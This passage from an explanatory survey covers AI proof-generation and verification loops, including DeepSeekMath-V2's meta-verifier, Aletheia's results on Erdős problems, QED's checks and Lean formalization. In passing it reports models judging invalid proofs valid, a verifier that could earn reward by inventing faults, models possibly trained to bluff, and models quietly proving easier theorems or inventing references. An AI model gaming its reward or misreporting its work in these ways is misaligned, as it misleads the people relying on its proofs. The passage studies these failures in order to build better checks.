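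Liu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. A vote over 128 single attempts failed on nine problems. The long chains solved five of those nine, including one that none of the 128 attempts had solved.

One of these successes took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens per call, all 128 single attempts together could have used at most about 8 million, so the methods had unequal budgets. The method doesn't carry over to proofs, because it relies on a vote and two sound proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common.

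### Training a model to check and revise

A developer who can change the weights can train a better checker. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* because models trained with rewards for correct final answers still wrote invalid proofs and judged them valid.

Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs, giving 1 to a rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed proof. The verifier learned to write an analysis and a score for each proof, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

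A verifier could earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right low score, even if it invented the faults it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and made its rating part of the verifier's reward. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's ratings were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, so part of the rise may come from analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

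Shao and colleagues then trained the proof writer to assess its own work. Let *s* be the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* the score the writer gives itself, and *m* the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's self-assessment. For output in the right format, the reward is

*R* = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s′* − *s*|)*m*.

The proof-writing model gets a higher reward for reporting an error than for hiding it, and the highest for fixing it. The reward is 0 if the model calls a fatally flawed proof perfect, 0.24 if it accurately describes the flaws, and 1 if it writes a sound proof and assesses it accurately.

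The trained model then refined its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, with 32 separate chains per problem. Average scores rose substantially as the limit on attempts per chain increased from one to eight. The proofs that the model itself scored highest were also much better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier marked these proofs, so human markers need to confirm the gains.

Experts marked the results of a larger search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The initial proofs alone required 4,096 checks per problem, so the result depends on a lot of computation as well as training.

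SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, trains a model more directly to revise its answers. The model answers a question and is then told to correct any mistakes. Training begins by improving the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would write. It then improves both, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Without these measures, the model may learn to write a better first answer and leave it unchanged.

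Training changes the weights in both SCoRe and DeepSeekMath-V2, but they stay fixed when the finished model runs in a loop.

### Aletheia and the problem of wrong proofs

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the loop to research mathematics. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all of which call a Gemini model. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it in ordinary language, and a reviser repairs it. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit.

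The design separates the finished solution from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that the model could then detect flaws it had missed while writing the solution. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem well supported, or that training may encourage models to bluff.

On 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia scored above 90% without internet access. It beat Deep Think, a Gemini system that explores several ideas in parallel, even when both used the same base model and Deep Think used more computation. This is a fairer comparison than Huang and Yang's, although the researchers couldn't control exactly how much computation Aletheia used. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those were right. Its ability to return no solution saves human checkers a lot of time.

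Open problems exposed the verifier's limits. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a December 2025 version on 700 questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The system returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and human graders reached a definite verdict on 200:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
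| Valid, but for a misreading of the problem | 50 |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 |

Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The solutions to the other five seemed new, though none was substantial enough for a research paper by itself.

More than two-thirds of the approved answers were wrong, but the verifier may have been better than that suggests. If the 63 valid answers were the only valid ones among the 700, the loop ended up approving about 22% of the rest. The system couldn't solve most of the problems, so the wrong answers it approved still outnumbered the valid ones by two to one. With the same verifier error rates, a much larger share of the approved answers would be correct on problems that the generator can usually solve.

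A later version of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia with two base models. Both versions offered solutions to only the same six problems. By majority expert opinion, one version got four right and the other five. Between them they solved all six, but this total counts only the better solution to each problem, which the team chose using its own expertise.

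In one failure, an extra verification prompt at the end classed a proof as fixable. The model revised the proof, but the new version still relied on an unjustified claim about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The claim needed a finiteness assumption that the problem didn't supply.

### QED and the systems of autumn 2026

An, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed the checks in *QED* around mistakes they had seen models make. Models sometimes proved an easier theorem than the one requested, so the verifier compares the statement with the original word by word. Models also invented or misquoted references, so the verifier looks up each source and confirms the exact wording. They wrote out easy steps in detail and covered hard ones with "clearly", so QED requires the writer to mark the difficult original steps and spell them out. The verifier checks the logic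 line by line only after the proof has passed the other tests.

For hard problems, QED also has a mode that separates planning from writing. When a proof fails, a component called the regulator decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again with a new approach. This keeps the writer from abandoning a good plan at the first difficult step.

Experts supplied 18 research projects whose solutions they didn't know, and QED solved five, at about $50 to $1,000 each. With GPT-5.5 as both writer and verifier, QED accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. That is a far better record than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, but 17 successes are compatible with an error rate of about 16%. They also don't show how many of the proofs QED rejected were sound.

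In early trials, An and colleagues found that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate call. GPT-5.5 later checked its own proofs successfully, probably because the checks were stricter or the model was better.

The researchers also tested parts of QED on two probability problems. GPT-5.5 Pro attempted each problem five separate times and never wrote a complete proof. Without the rule about marking difficult steps, QED proved the easier half of each result and only sketched the harder half. These tests show that the rules can prevent incomplete proofs, but they don't compare QED with single attempts at equal cost, because the successful runs cost about $1,000 and $200.

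By autumn 2026, developers were checking long proofs section by section as well as whole. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google Research system that divides a proof into sections and records which ones depend on which. Reviewers look for counterexamples, circular arguments and hidden assumptions. The system sends a section that fails back for revision and leaves finished work elsewhere unchanged. It also checks the assembled proof, because two sections can each look sound but define the same term differently.

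*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes two related systems, Danus and Pharos, that check each small claim before other claims can build on it. The writers keep their notes from round to round, but every check starts with a fresh context. If a claim turns out to be false, the system withdraws it and everything that depends on it. One Danus run accepted 3,157 claims, of which the main theorem needed only 499. As *Turing Agent* (2026) points out, a language model's approval of such claims is not a formal proof, so one false acceptance can affect many later claims before anyone notices.

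Liu reports that OSVerify, a checking system he helped develop, found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints after the company's internal review had missed them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

### Ordinary language or a proof assistant

A proof assistant such as Lean avoids these false acceptances. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects proof sketches, however persuasively they are written. In a refinement loop, its error messages play the same role as a compiler's.

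Many systems use both kinds of checking. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas writes and revises a proof in ordinary language until its verifier accepts it. Another agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean and fills the gaps. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote the original proof and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checked the formal proof, so neither model had to be reliable at judging whether it was correct.

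In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI systems attempted 68 open problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and only formally verified solutions counted. They solved five. The successful system succeeded in 3% of attempts, which works out at about $10,000 per solution. Formal checking removes the need for experts to sort through wrong proofs, as they had to with 137 of Aletheia's.

Lean doesn't check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. It would have accepted the 50 Aletheia proofs that were valid for a misread problem if the formal statements had contained the same misreadings. In one Erdős problem, the mistake was in Erdős's own paper, and the database had copied it accurately. Liu describes a dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with an added force. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, but critics questioned whether the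 formal statement matched the statement in words.

Formal proofs can also be hard to learn from. In November 2026, L. Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with Claude. According to Liu, the release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Lean's libraries also cover only a small part of the research literature, so a short argument in a specialised field may require a lot of background work before the kernel can check it.

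Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tried to make ordinary-language proof checking stricter. The model expands each step and records which facts come from the proof itself, which come from outside and which are trivial. It accepts a proof only if it can justify every step. On 21 proofs that experts had graded, a check of the whole text caught eight of the ten invalid ones. Sun's method caught all ten but failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs. One of those three relied on a convention of the field, missing from the model's knowledge, that certain groups are linear.

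### Which part of the loop does the work?

Most of these systems changed the model, the prompts and the amount of computation at the same time. Lin and colleagues note that differences in human involvement, disclosure and evaluation also make it hard to attribute the leading systems' results to any single component. A few narrower comparisons help separate the effects of individual components.

**Stronger models.** In *FrontierMath Erdős*, every system had the same budget per problem, and only the newest model solved any. Google's Deep Think needed about a hundredth as much computation in January 2026 as in July 2025 to reach the same score on olympiad problems.

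More computation raised Deep Think's score on those problems a great deal, but the gains eventually levelled off. Aletheia did better with the same base model, so computation alone can't explain its result.

The clearest evidence about checking comes from OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors and another judges whether each is real. Liu compares it with simpler methods that use the same model, gpt-oss-120b. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected while rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones.

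| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 checks | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a trained judge | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Repeating the check helped on all three sets. Splitting the task between two agents helped further, and OSVerify beat voting at every matched token budget, so its advantage didn't come from extra computation. Training the agent that judges errors brought a large gain on one set, a small gain on another and a slight loss on Hard2Verify. The FirstProof set has only 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit on false rejections allows just one, and one doubtful grade could shift the figures. The developers deliberately chose a weak model, and a stronger one may benefit less.

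There is less evidence for strict criteria, and it comes mainly from QED's two probability problems and Sun's 21 proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a trained verifier can support an excellent system, but its search also used thousands of checks.

These comparisons also do not show how much revision contributes. A system with a good verifier could discard every rejected proof, write a new one from scratch and still end up with a sound proof. To measure the value of revision, researchers would need to compare revising with restarting, using the same model, verifier and token budget, and have experts mark the accepted proofs. Olausson and colleagues' experiments with code suggest that neither method would always do better, and that revision would work best when the rejected draft was nearly correct.
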